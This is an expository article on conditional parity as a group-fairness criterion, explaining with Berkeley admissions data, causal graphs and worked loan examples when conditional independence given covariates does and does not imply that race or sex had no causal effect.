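# Group fairness as conditional independence given covariates, and the causal assumptions behind it

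## Comparing groups with covariates held fixed

Group fairness is a family of statistical standards for judging whether a decision process treats groups equally. A sensitive attribute, which is a personal characteristic such as race or sex that should not affect the outcome, defines the groups, and each standard requires some rate or average to match across them. Psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s, and computer scientists took up the subject when banks, employers and courts began to rely on predictive models. One group fairness standard, conditional parity, requires equal outcomes among people who are alike in chosen respects, such as income or qualifications. It describes patterns in data, but people often take it to show that race or sex had no effect on the outcome, a causal conclusion that requires assumptions beyond the data.

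### Equal rates

Let A stand for the attribute, with A=1 for the disadvantaged group and A=0 for the other, and let Y stand for the outcome, say Y=1 when a bank approves a loan and Y=0 when it refuses. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, is the condition that both groups have the same rate:

P(Y=1 | A=1) = P(Y=1 | A=0)

The vertical bar means "among people with". The shorthand is Y ⊥ A, or "Y is independent of A", which means that knowing a person's group doesn't help you predict the outcome. Much of the early work on algorithmic fairness adopted this criterion, and *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) calls it arguably still the most widely studied. Part of its appeal is that it needs little data. Detention rates by race, for example, can be counted directly. By contrast, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prediction-Based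 Decisions and Fairness* that nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if released, and that arrest records may misstate offending more for one group than for another.

Groups may differ in ways that bear on the decision. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, give the example of Washington State, where the American Civil Liberties Union reported that an African American adult was 2.8 times as likely as a white adult to face a misdemeanour cannabis charge. Police targeting, different rates of cannabis use, or both could produce that ratio, and the ratio alone does not show which. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, remark that doctors have no reason to want equal rates of diagnosis in men and women for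 a disease that is more common in one sex. They add that a disparity in rates is not necessarily discrimination in law, although under European Union rules it may be enough to shift the burden of proof to the respondent.

So people ask for a comparison of like with like. The standard illustration is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973, when the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap looks very different department by department. These are the figures for the six largest:

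| Department | Admission rate, women | Admission rate, men | Number of women applying | Number of men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 60% | 25 | 520 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments, yet the overall admission rate was about 44% for men and about 30% for women. The overall gap arose because about half of the men, but only about 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Weighting the women's departmental rates by the men's pattern of applications gives women an overall rate of about 51%. In their original study of all the departments, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women after adjusting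 for department.

### Conditional parity

Ritov and colleagues observe that any claim of discrimination compares two groups. A woman at a consulting firm who complains of sex discrimination is usually comparing herself with men in her own position. She implicitly accepts that the firm may pay senior staff more than junior staff. A full statement of her claim therefore names both the sensitive attribute, sex, and the characteristic on which the firm may legitimately differentiate, position.

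Write X for such characteristics, the covariates. Conditional parity is then the condition that, for every value x of the covariates and every value y of the outcome,

P(Y=y | A=1, X=x) = P(Y=y | A=0, X=x)

or Y ⊥ A | X for short. Among people with the same X, group membership carries no further information about Y. When the outcome is a yes or a no, this only means equal rates within each stratum, that is, within each set of people who share the same X. For an outcome such as salary it demands more than equal averages: if senior women and senior men earn the same on average but the men's salaries spread much more widely, conditional parity fails. Other names for the condition are conditional statistical parity and conditional demographic parity. Which characteristics belong in X is a moral and legal choice that, as Grazioso and colleagues stress, the mathematics does not make for anyone.

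Neither kind of parity implies the other. The Berkeley admissions data show that rates can be equal or nearly equal within departments but unequal overall. The reverse is also possible. Suppose two departments each have 100 male and 100 female applicants, and one admits 60 men and 40 women while the other admits 40 men and 60 women. The overall admission rate is then 50% for both men and women, because the disparities in the two departments cancel.

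The outcome Y can be a decision made by a person or a rule, a model's prediction, or something recorded later. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the condition for decisions with courts that detain Black and white defendants at equal rates when they have the same number of prior convictions. For predictions, machine learning papers tend to write Ŷ and keep Y for what actually happened. *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (Vologdin, Tao and Gilad, 2026) applies the condition to a dataset before anyone has trained a model on it. One of its criteria, for a widely used file of American incomes, is that earning more than $50,000 should be independent of sex among people who work the same number of hours a week. The algebra is the same for every kind of outcome, but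 the meaning of a violation differs. A gap in a bank's approvals suggests a problem with the bank's decisions, while a gap in incomes could have arisen at almost any point in a person's life.

### Benchmark analysis

Social scientists were making the same comparison before the fairness literature had a name for it. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, use the term benchmark analysis for studies that compare outcomes between groups after adjusting for relevant factors, and they list examples from banking, employment, education, healthcare, housing and criminal justice. Usually the adjustment takes the form of a regression, an equation such as

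E[Y | A, X] = α + βA + γX

where E[Y | A, X] is the average outcome among people with a given attribute and given covariates. The coefficient β is the gap between the groups that remains once X is accounted for. If conditional parity holds and the equation has the right form, β is zero. The converse is weaker. A single β pools the gaps across all values of X, so gaps that run in opposite directions can cancel here too.

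A typical study estimates the difference in lending rates between Black and white applicants after adjusting for credit score, income and savings. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, note that such work generally assumes the analyst has all the relevant covariates. If loan officers also considered a factor the analyst didn't observe, and that factor differs between the groups, the estimate will be biased. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, show that adding controls irrelevant to the decision can also distort the estimate.

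### Potential outcomes and the average treatment effect

Researchers often describe the results of benchmark analysis as an effect of race or sex. Courts reason similarly. Ritov and colleagues cite a 1996 employment case in which the judges' central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and everything else had been the same. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, find the same idea in the "but-for" test that the US Supreme Court applied in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). Conditional parity, as defined so far, concerns only what happened, so it does not address these counterfactual questions.

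Potential outcomes are the usual notation for the difference. For each person, Y(1) is the outcome if A=1 and Y(0) is the outcome if A=0, so the effect of the attribute on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Gaebler and colleagues give the example of prosecutors who decide whether to bring charges after reading a police report. An experiment could randomly change "white" to "Black" in some reports and "Black" to "white" in others. Y(1) is then the decision on a report that describes the suspect as Black, and Y(0) is the decision on an otherwise identical report that describes the suspect as white. This experiment changes the prosecutor's perception of the suspect's race, and it is harder to say what changing the race itself would mean. In a real case, the prosecutor reads only one version of the report, so nobody observes both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same suspect.

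Because individual effects are out of reach, analysts turn to averages. The average treatment effect, or ATE, is

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

with the average taken over the whole population. The word "treatment" comes from medicine, and so does the example in the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), which tabulates both potential outcomes for twenty relatives of the god Zeus. With a heart transplant ten of the twenty would die, and without one ten would die, so the ATE is exactly zero. Yet the transplant matters to twelve of them: it would kill six who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. The same thing could happen in lending. A bank that turned down some women because of their sex, and approved an equal number of others for the same reason, would show an ATE of zero. "No average effect" is a weaker claim than "no effect on anyone".

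An ATE of zero is also different from "no difference between the groups". The observed difference, E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0], compares two different sets of people, while the ATE compares the same people under two conditions. The two quantities can differ whenever the groups differ in something else that affects Y. Drawing a causal diagram is the way to keep track of these other factors.

### Causal graphs

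A causal graph represents variables as points and direct effects as arrows, and the arrows never form a loop. Three points are enough to show why holding a variable fixed can help or harm. Two are a possible cause and a possible effect, and the result of holding the third fixed depends on how arrows connect it to them.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, or a proxy for such a cause. Hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and burglaries, so they rise and fall together over the year although neither affects the other. We can remove this misleading association by holding the confounder fixed, which here means comparing only days with the same temperature.

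A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. Rain makes roads slippery, and slippery roads lead to crashes. Someone who compared rainy and dry days on which the roads were equally slippery might find no difference in crashes and wrongly conclude that rain is harmless, because the adjustment removed a real effect. Department choice at Berkeley is a mediator if an applicant's sex influenced where they applied, through upbringing, schooling or a department's reputation among women.

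A collider is a common effect of two or more variables. For example, a car may fail to start because its battery is flat or because its tank is empty. These faults are unrelated across cars in general, but among cars that won't start, a full tank makes a flat battery much more likely. Looking only at cases with one value of a collider thus creates an association between causes that were unrelated. Police records that include only people who were stopped can have this structure if both race and conduct influence whom officers stop.

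The data do not show which way the causal arrows point. Suppose X is a confounder in one graph, A ← X → Y, and a mediator in another, A → X → Y, and A has no other link to Y in either. Both graphs imply Y ⊥ A | X, and an analyst could not determine which is right from records of these three variables, however many there were. But A has no effect on Y in the confounder graph, while in the mediator graph it may have a large effect, all of it through X.

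Real cases mix these patterns. Mitchell and colleagues sketch a graph for hiring in which history shapes both a person's race and the wealth of the family they are born into. Race and family wealth each affect education, and all three affect whether an employer makes an offer. In this graph, family wealth is a confounder and education is a mediator. An analyst who holds only family wealth fixed measures the whole effect of race on hiring, including the part that goes through education. If the analyst also holds education fixed, the comparison captures at most the part of the effect that bypasses education.

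Anthis and Veitch reach a related result for predictive models. They identify the observable parity condition that is equivalent to a person's prediction being the same had they belonged to another group. This condition depends on the causal graph. Suppose race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime but not whether a person commits it. Under Anthis and Veitch's assumptions, a prediction of reoffending is then unaffected by race exactly when it satisfies statistical parity. If race and reoffending are instead associated because both influence who enters the dataset, the equivalent condition is equal prediction rates among people with the same true outcome.

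A finding that Y ⊥ A | X does not by itself establish that A has no effect on Y. Even when it can be interpreted that way, it leaves open whether the absent effect is A's total effect or only the part that does not pass through the covariates.

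## When conditional independence means no causal effect

If three assumptions all hold, the gap between the groups at a given value of the covariates equals the average effect of the attribute on people with that value. Conditional parity then means that the attribute has no average effect, either within each stratum or overall, though it may still affect individuals.

### The three assumptions

Unconfoundedness is the condition that, among people with the same covariates, group membership carries no information about the potential outcomes:

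(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ A | X

Unconfoundedness looks like conditional parity, Y ⊥ A | X, but is a very different condition. Suppose researchers send a bank a batch of identical applications, with a man's name on a random half and a woman's name on the rest, and the bank approves every man and refuses every woman. Unconfoundedness holds because the names were assigned at random, but conditional parity fails as badly as it can. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains why unconfoundedness is also called ignorability: once you know X, the distribution of the potential outcomes does not depend on A, so A is "ignorable".

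Positivity is the condition that both groups can occur at every value of the covariates that occurs at all:

0 < P(A=1 | X=x) < 1

Positivity fails when some people have no one in the other group with the same covariates to be compared with. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) compares two standards of fairness for the Berkeley case. The observational standard concerns the admission rates in the records, and the interventional standard concerns the rates that would result if someone could set each applicant's sex and department. A university that meets the interventional standard also meets the observational one, but the reverse requires positivity. For example, a department with no female applicants passes any check of its records, however it would have treated a woman's application.

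Consistency is the condition that the outcome we observe for a person is the potential outcome that goes with that person's actual group:

Y = Y(A)

A person with A=1 has Y = Y(1), and a person with A=0 has Y = Y(0). The notation also requires that one person's outcome not depend on other people's attributes. *Causal Inference* calls such dependence interference. It could occur at a bank with a fixed number of loans, where lending to one applicant means turning down another.

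Observational data alone cannot test unconfoundedness or consistency, as *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (2020) points out. Both assumptions have to be justified by knowledge of how the data arose.

### From a gap to an effect

Take the difference in average outcome between the groups at a single value x. Positivity is what gives this expression a meaning, because each average needs people to average over:

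E[Y | A=1, X=x] − E[Y | A=0, X=x]

By consistency, the observed outcomes in group 1 are values of Y(1) and those in group 0 are values of Y(0), so the difference equals

E[Y(1) | A=1, X=x] − E[Y(0) | A=0, X=x]

This still compares two different sets of people. By unconfoundedness, the average of Y(1) among members of group 1 with covariates x is the same as its average among everyone with covariates x, and likewise for Y(0) and group 0. We can therefore drop A from both conditions:

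E[Y(1) | X=x] − E[Y(0) | X=x]

Both averages now run over the same people, and a difference of averages is the average of the differences:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X=x]

This is the conditional effect. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* states the result as a theorem titled "Conditioning on X Removes Selection Bias", where selection bias is the part of a gap that exists because the groups differed to begin with.

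The same steps work for whole distributions. For any outcome value y,

P(Y=y | A=a, X=x) = P(Y(a)=y | A=a, X=x) = P(Y(a)=y | X=x)

where consistency gives the first equality and unconfoundedness the second. Conditional parity requires the left-hand side to be the same for a=1 and a=0, so under the three assumptions it holds exactly when Y(1) and Y(0) have the same distribution at every x. Athey, Nareklishvili and Spiess (2026), in *Debiased Conditional Independence Tests for Causal Effects*, rely on this equivalence to turn a hypothesis about potential outcomes into one that an analyst can test with observed data.

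### Averaging over the covariates

To get the ATE, multiply the gap at each x by the share of the whole population with that x, and add up:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = Σₓ P(X=x) × (E[Y | A=1, X=x] − E[Y | A=0, X=x])

The ATE also requires positivity. If one stratum contains only one group, the conditional effect in that stratum can't be identified, so the sum is missing a term and the ATE can't be identified either.

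This sum differs from a raw comparison in its weights. A raw comparison weights each group's outcomes by that group's own mix of covariates, which can mislead in either direction. In *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) invent a school system that may be biased against teachers whose classes start the year with low scores. In poor neighbourhoods it fires 1% of teachers with low-scoring classes and 2% of those with high-scoring classes. In rich neighbourhoods it fires 25% and 6.75%. Half the schools are in each kind of neighbourhood, but 80% of classes in poor neighbourhoods start with low scores and 80% of those in rich neighbourhoods start with high scores. Overall, the system fires 5.8% of both kinds of teacher, so the raw gap is zero. Weighting the two kinds of neighbourhood equally gives firing rates of 13% for teachers with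 low-scoring classes and about 4.4% for the others. The raw comparison gives the 25% rate less weight because few teachers in rich neighbourhoods have low-scoring classes.

If conditional parity holds, every term in the sum is zero, so the ATE is zero. The converse does not hold, because nonzero terms can cancel.

### A bank and two regions

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for a loan, 500 from each of two groups. In group 0, 400 applicants live in region 1 and 100 in region 2. In group 1, the numbers are reversed. The attribute here is the group as the loan officer perceives it. The officer learns an applicant's group from a form that already lists the address, so this attribute cannot have affected where anyone lives. (If group membership had shaped where people live, we would be using the same figures to answer a different question.) Suppose also that the three assumptions hold with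 region as the only covariate.

In the first version of the example the bank approves 60% of applicants from region 1 and 20% from region 2, whatever their group.

| Table one | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 0.6 (240 of 400) | 0.6 (60 of 100) | 0 |
| Region 2 | 0.2 (20 of 100) | 0.2 (80 of 400) | 0 |
| Both regions | 0.52 (260 of 500) | 0.28 (140 of 500) | −0.24 |

The raw gap is 24 percentage points, and all of it comes from where people live. Conditional parity holds, both conditional effects are zero, and the ATE is zero.

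In the second version the bank treats group 0 as before, but approves 70% of group 1 applicants from region 1 and 10% of those from region 2.

| Table two | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 0.6 (240 of 400) | 0.7 (70 of 100) | +0.1 |
| Region 2 | 0.2 (20 of 100) | 0.1 (40 of 400) | −0.1 |
| Both regions | 0.52 (260 of 500) | 0.22 (110 of 500) | −0.30 |

Conditional parity now fails in both regions, but the ATE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0 because half of all applicants live in each region. The bank would approve 400 of the 1,000 applicants whether the officer took them all for members of group 1 (350 approvals in region 1 and 50 in region 2) or for members of group 0 (300 and 100).

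Most members of group 1 live in region 2, where being in that group lowers their chance of approval. The bank approves 110 members of group 1 and would have approved 140 at group 0's rates, so the average effect on group 1 is −30/500, or −0.06. The ATE is zero only because the effect on group 0 is equal and opposite. Members of group 0 mostly live in region 1 and would have received 290 approvals instead of 260 if the officer had taken them for members of group 1. Group 1 actually lost 30 approvals, but nobody in group 0 received the hypothetical gain that offsets this loss in the ATE.

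Of the raw gap of −0.30 in this second table, the effect on group 1 accounts for −0.06. The other −0.24 is the gap that would remain if the bank applied group 0's rates to everyone, and it equals the whole gap in the first table.

### Four strengths of "no effect"

"The attribute has no effect" can therefore mean several things. The table below runs from the strongest claim to the weakest.

| Claim | Formal statement | Other name |
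|---|---|---|
| No individual effect | Y(1) = Y(0) for every person | Fisher's sharp null |
| Equal distributions | Y(1) and Y(0) have the same distribution at every x | Conditional parity, under the three assumptions |
| No conditional effect | The mean of Y(1) − Y(0) is zero at every x | Conditional version of Neyman's null |
| No average effect | The mean of Y(1) − Y(0) is zero in the whole population | Neyman's null |

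Each claim implies those below it. If nobody's outcome would change, the distributions of outcomes cannot change. Equal distributions have equal means, and if the mean effect is zero in every stratum, it is zero overall. *Evaluating the Conservativeness of Robust Sandwich Variance Estimator* (2023) gives these implications for the sharp, conditional and average claims, and Athey and colleagues place equal distributions between the sharp claim and the conditional one. None of the converses holds in general.

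**Equal distributions do not imply "no individual effect".** Suppose the bank sends each application at random to one of two officers. One approves only members of group 0, and the other approves only members of group 1. Every applicant's result depends on group membership, yet the approval rate is one half for both groups in every region. If an analyst recorded which officer handled each application and added that to X, conditional parity would fail. What equal distributions rule out therefore depends on how finely the covariates divide people.

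When a decision is yes or no, equal approval rates still allow individual effects, but they limit how many applicants can be affected. In region 2 of table one, the bank would approve 20% of applicants if the officer took them all to be in group 1, and 20% if the officer took them all to be in group 0. Applicants who would be approved only as members of group 1 are part of the first 20%, and those who would be approved only as members of group 0 are part of the second, so at most 40% of applicants can have a result that depends on their group. In region 1, the bank would refuse 40% in each case, and the same reasoning applied to refusals gives a maximum of 80%. In both regions the share could also be zero, and we cannot determine from the approval rates where in the range it falls.

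The heart transplants in Zeus's family, which change the fate of twelve relatives but not the number of deaths, have the same structure. The two distributions of outcomes are identical, and so are their variances. *Causal Inference* adds that even a randomised trial could not reveal how much the effect varies from person to person, because no one sees both outcomes for the same individual. Bhadane and colleagues prove a similar result for Berkeley, in a model with no hidden common causes. Any admissions data compatible with equal rates in each department are also compatible with sex having made no difference to the decision on any applicant to a given department. Observational data therefore cannot distinguish equal rates within departments from the absence of any individual effect, and the same test of conditional independence has to serve for both hypotheses.

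When an outcome takes more than two values, the average effect given the covariates can be zero even though the distributions differ. Suppose the outcome Y is the size of a loan, and every applicant in a given region would receive $10,000 as a member of group 0. As members of group 1, half would receive $5,000 and half $15,000. The average is $10,000 in both cases, but the difference in distributions matters if applicants need a minimum amount. If a small business needs $12,000 to open, half of the applicants could open one as members of group 1 and none could as members of group 0. Conditional parity, unlike equal means, protects against this because, as Ritov and colleagues observe, if an outcome satisfies conditional parity, so does anything computed from that outcome alone.

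When the outcome is binary, its mean determines its whole distribution. If Y is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the mean is the probability of approval, and the probability of refusal is one minus that. A zero conditional effect at every x is therefore equivalent to equal distributions at every x, so the four claims reduce to three for binary decisions.

The average effect can be zero even when the effects conditional on x are not, as table two shows. Bhadane and colleagues mention a similar example, in which one Berkeley department favours men and another favours women, and *Nonparametric tests of the causal null with non-discrete exposures* (2020) makes the general point that effects which differ between strata can average to zero. If the effect is the same at every x, then a zero average effect does imply no conditional effect, since a constant with an average of zero is zero. That is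 a strong assumption about discrimination, because different officers, branches and regions may well treat the same group differently.

### FACE and FACT

Some researchers define fairness directly by an average effect. Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argue that to ask whether decisions discriminate on average is to ask whether the attribute has a causal effect on them. They propose two criteria. A decision rule is fair on average causal effect, or FACE, if

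E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = 0

It is fair on average causal effect on the treated, or FACT, if

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A=1] = 0

In medicine, "the treated" are the people who received the treatment, and here they are the members of group 1. In Khademi and colleagues' hiring example, FACE compares the company's hiring rate if all its applicants were women with its rate if they were all men. FACT looks only at the women who applied, and compares the company's decisions about them with those it would have made if they had been men with their other attributes unchanged. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes FACE as a criterion for the population and FACT as a criterion for the group.

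FACE, which requires a zero ATE, is the weakest of the four claims. FACT does not fit in the same ordering, because neither FACE nor FACT implies the other. Under unconfoundedness, both criteria require a weighted average of the conditional effects to be zero. FACE weights each x by its share of the whole population, P(X=x), while FACT weights it by its share of group 1, P(X=x | A=1). If every conditional effect is zero, both averages are zero, so conditional parity implies both criteria.

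Table two satisfies FACE but violates FACT, with an effect on group 1 of −0.06. The reverse happens if the bank approves 80% of group 1 applicants in region 1 and 15% in region 2. It then approves 80 + 60 = 140 members of group 1, the same number as it would at group 0's rates, so FACT holds. But the conditional effects are +0.2 and −0.05, and the ATE is +0.075, which violates FACE. Khademi and colleagues found that the two criteria can also disagree in real records of arrests after police stops.

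A cautious auditor might ask for both FACE and FACT. In the two-region example that would be enough, because the conditional effects average to zero under both sets of weights only if both effects are zero. With three regions, the bank could satisfy FACE and FACT while treating the groups differently in all three.

FACT does need weaker assumptions. The data already contain Y(1) for every member of group 1, so the analyst has to infer only what would have happened to these people under A=0. That requires Y(0), but not Y(1), to be independent of A given X, and it requires group 0 to have members only at the values of X that occur in group 1. FACT is also closer to what a complainant usually wants to know, which is whether her group lost out, rather than whether losses and hypothetical gains balance across the population.

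People who design decision rules have nonetheless adopted FACE as a target. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) suggests constraining the ATE when any influence of the attribute on the outcome would be inappropriate, and *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) cites a zero average effect as a constraint in recent work on fair learning. A zero ATE is much weaker than the first paper's rationale requires. If any influence is inappropriate, so is every individual effect, but a zero ATE still allows the bank in table two to favour group 1 in one region and penalise it in the other.

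Makhlouf and colleagues calculate both averages for 24 invented job applicants, listing for each the actual hiring decision and the decision the company would have made had the applicant been of the other sex. The company hires 5 of the 12 women and 5 of the 12 men, so the raw gap is zero. It would have hired 12 of the 24 applicants if all had been women and 9 if all had been men, so the ATE is 1/8 in favour of women. Of the 12 women, it hires 5 and would have hired 4 had they been men, an effect of 1/12. The hiring rule therefore fails both FACE and FACT, even though it hires women and men at equal rates.

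The invented figures also show how much the derivation depends on unconfoundedness. Twelve of the applicants want jobs with flexible hours. The company hires 2 of the 8 women and 1 of the 4 men among them, a quarter of each, so conditional parity holds in this stratum. Yet it would have hired 4 of the 12 had all of them been women and only 3 had all been men. This is because it would have hired half of the 4 men had they been women, compared with a quarter of the 8 actual women. Y(1) therefore depends on A even among people who want the same kind of job, and the conditional effect is 1/12 although the observed gap is zero.

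## Unconfoundedness: what it requires and what happens when it fails

Unconfoundedness failed in the flexible-hours example because the women and the men differed in a way that the covariates did not capture. Researchers can rule out such systematic differences when they assign a treatment by lottery. They cannot assign race or sex this way, so the argument for unconfoundedness must rest on an account of where the attribute comes from.

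### Sex, race and their causes

A confounder must influence the attribute or stand in for something that does. Chance at conception determines a person's sex, and it is hard to think of anything in a bank's or a university's records that could have influenced it. Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, state that unconfoundedness holds trivially for attributes that have no causes of their own, such as age and gender. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, compare biological sex to a treatment randomised at birth, whose total effect a researcher can estimate from the plain difference between men and women. On this view X can be empty, and the raw gap is the ATE. Bhadane and colleagues apply the assumption to admissions at Berkeley. If nothing confounds sex, an analyst can test whether sex directly affected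 admission even when something unrecorded influenced both the choice of department and the decision.

The argument is strongest for a whole population. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, accept it there, but only as an approximation, loosely comparing a country's population to a large randomised trial. For law school applicants, the argument requires much more, namely that every man who applied would, if born female, also have gone to college and sat the admission test, with grades indistinguishable from those of the women who applied. They point out that in the 1950s, most men at college would probably not have been there if they had been born female.

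Conditioning on covariates that sex may have affected causes a similar difficulty. Binkyte and colleagues give the example of applicants to a technical profession. Because of social expectations, a woman who applies is likely to be more motivated than the average man who applies, so the two are not exchangeable even though they chose the same profession. The randomness of sex at birth justifies comparing all women with all men, but not comparing women and men matched on something that happened later.

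The argument fails earlier for race. Fawkes and colleagues observe that in America and many other Western countries, a child's race at birth is correlated with the family's education, socioeconomic status and neighbourhood. These circumstances are likely to affect almost any outcome measured later in life, and the child's own race did not cause them. Parents pass on both their race and these circumstances, so ancestry is a common cause of the attribute and the outcome.

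Viviano and Bradic make an exception for race on these grounds and suggest adding the parents' characteristics to the covariates. This is the right kind of remedy, but it works only to the extent that the records cover those characteristics, and loan and court files rarely contain much about a person's parents. Recording only the parents' race would not be enough because, as Fawkes and colleagues note, it is associated with the same circumstances one generation back, so the problem recurs. They decline to assume unconfoundedness for race at any stage, partly because it is unclear which of these circumstances a comparison between races should adjust for. That depends on what "changing a person's race" means, which is a question about consistency.

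The literature does not always treat race and sex separately. Binkyte and colleagues say that race depends on many ancestral factors, but later say that hidden confounders are unlikely for both sex and race because neither is likely to have an earlier cause. For race, the first statement is more credible wherever families inherit wealth and place of residence.

### Why an analyst cannot check the assumption

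Unconfoundedness relates outcomes the analyst observes to outcomes nobody observes. In region 1 of the first table of the bank example, 400 members of group 0 and 100 members of group 1 applied, and the bank approved 60% of each, or 240 and 60 applicants. The records don't show how many of the 400 in group 0 it would have approved as members of group 1. That number could be anything from 0 to 400, so if the officer had taken all 500 applicants for members of group 1, the approval rate could have been anything from 12% to 92%. Similarly, the rate with everyone in group 0 could have been anything from 48% to 68%. The conditional effect therefore lies somewhere between −56 and +44 percentage points. Under unconfoundedness, both missing rates are 60% and the effect is zero, but other values would have produced the same records.

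For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero. A larger sample doesn't narrow it. Observational data therefore cannot show whether an effect is positive or negative without some assumption about the missing outcomes.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022) write in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* that, in practice, analysts include as many pre-treatment covariates as they can, hoping that the remaining variation in treatment is close to random. An analyst can check whether two groups match on the recorded covariates, but not whether they match on unrecorded ones.

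### Perceived attributes and recorded inputs

Unconfoundedness is easiest to defend when A is the group that a decider perceives, Y is that decider's own decision, and the records contain everything else the decider used. Rahmattalabi and Xiang recommend placing the treatment at the moment when a particular decider perceives the attribute, so that anything already fixed by then can serve as a covariate.

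Why recorded inputs are enough takes only a few lines to show. Write the decision as

Y = f(A, X, E)

where f is the decider's way of deciding, X is every input apart from the perceived attribute, and E is whatever else makes decisions vary, such as the officer's mood. If we set the attribute to a, the potential outcome is Y(a) = f(a, X, E). Among people with X = x it is f(a, x, E), and only E still varies from person to person. So if E is unrelated to A among people with the same X, the potential outcomes are unrelated to A as well, and unconfoundedness holds.

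Family wealth may be associated with race, and it may also affect an applicant's savings, credit score and address. But it can influence the decision only through inputs that reached the officer, and the analyst holds all of those fixed. An analyst using this approach therefore needs to know what the decision-maker saw, but doesn't need to answer the harder question of what causes race.

The condition on E can still fail. If a branch tends to send applicants from one group to its stricter officer, E is related to A, because E includes which officer handles the file. To avoid this, the analyst has to record who handled each file, or the bank has to assign files at random.

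An auditor of an algorithm can in principle meet these conditions exactly. The program is f, its input file contains A and X, and most scoring models have no random element E. An auditor with access to the program can also do without unconfoundedness by running each application twice, once with each value of A, and observing both potential outcomes. If the program does not take the attribute as an input, the two runs never differ and the effect is zero by construction. The scores can still favour one group. Binkyte and colleagues describe *County of Cook v. HSBC* (2014), a credit-scoring case in which the system used applicants' addresses and favoured white areas. Whether an address is an acceptable input is a separate question from whether perceived race affected the score.

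Outsiders often lack such access. Binkyte and colleagues report an estimate that reverse engineering the DNA-matching program at issue in *State of New Jersey v. Pickett* (2021) could take up to eight and a half years. In their reading, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 would have let claimants demand evidence that a firm had complied with technical standards, but not the code that a causal analysis needs.

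Unconfoundedness is harder to defend for human decision-makers than for algorithms because nobody can list all the information the humans used. A loan officer who meets an applicant hears an accent, notices clothes and may remember a conversation with the applicant's employer, and none of this goes into the file. The officer may not know which of these things affected the decision. Prosecutors who decide from a written police report come closest to an algorithm, provided they don't also speak to the arresting officer. A regression on the same covariates therefore supports a firmer causal conclusion about a scoring model whose inputs are all recorded than about a loan officer who interviews applicants.

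Rahmattalabi and Xiang note that choosing a later moment lets more variables count as covariates, which makes the assumption more plausible, but the analyst can then no longer detect earlier discrimination. Suppose a company's interviewers give women unfairly low scores and a manager then hires strictly by score. An analysis of the manager's decisions that holds scores fixed will correctly show no effect of perceived gender, but it will miss the discrimination at the interview.

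The argument also does not extend to outcomes that nobody decides, such as income, health and reoffending, because these have no file of inputs. It therefore does not support the criterion that Vologdin and colleagues apply to American incomes.

### A hidden cause, in both directions

Suppose 500 people from each group apply to a bank for a loan, all from the same region. The officer can see whether an applicant has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay the loan if the applicant cannot, but the records leave out this variable, U. In group 0, 60% of applicants have a guarantor, and in group 1, 20% do. The officer's perception of an applicant's group did not cause this difference, because it arose before the officer saw anyone's form, perhaps because families in group 0 are richer. A guarantor raises the chance of approval from 0.2 to 0.7.

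The table shows what happens if the perceived group has no effect, and what happens if being in group 1 adds 0.20 to everyone's chance of approval.

| | Group 0 | Group 1, no effect | Group 1, effect of +0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a guarantor | 0.7 (210 of 300) | 0.7 (70 of 100) | 0.9 (90 of 100) |
| Without a guarantor | 0.2 (40 of 200) | 0.2 (80 of 400) | 0.4 (160 of 400) |
| All applicants | 0.50 (250 of 500) | 0.30 (150 of 500) | 0.50 (250 of 500) |
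| Gap from group 0 | | −0.20 | 0 |

An auditor who has only the bank's records sees the row for all applicants. If group membership has no effect on the bank's decisions, the auditor still finds a gap of 20 points among people with the same recorded covariates and may wrongly accuse the bank of discrimination. If the effect is +0.20, the auditor finds perfect conditional parity even though the bank consistently favours group 1.

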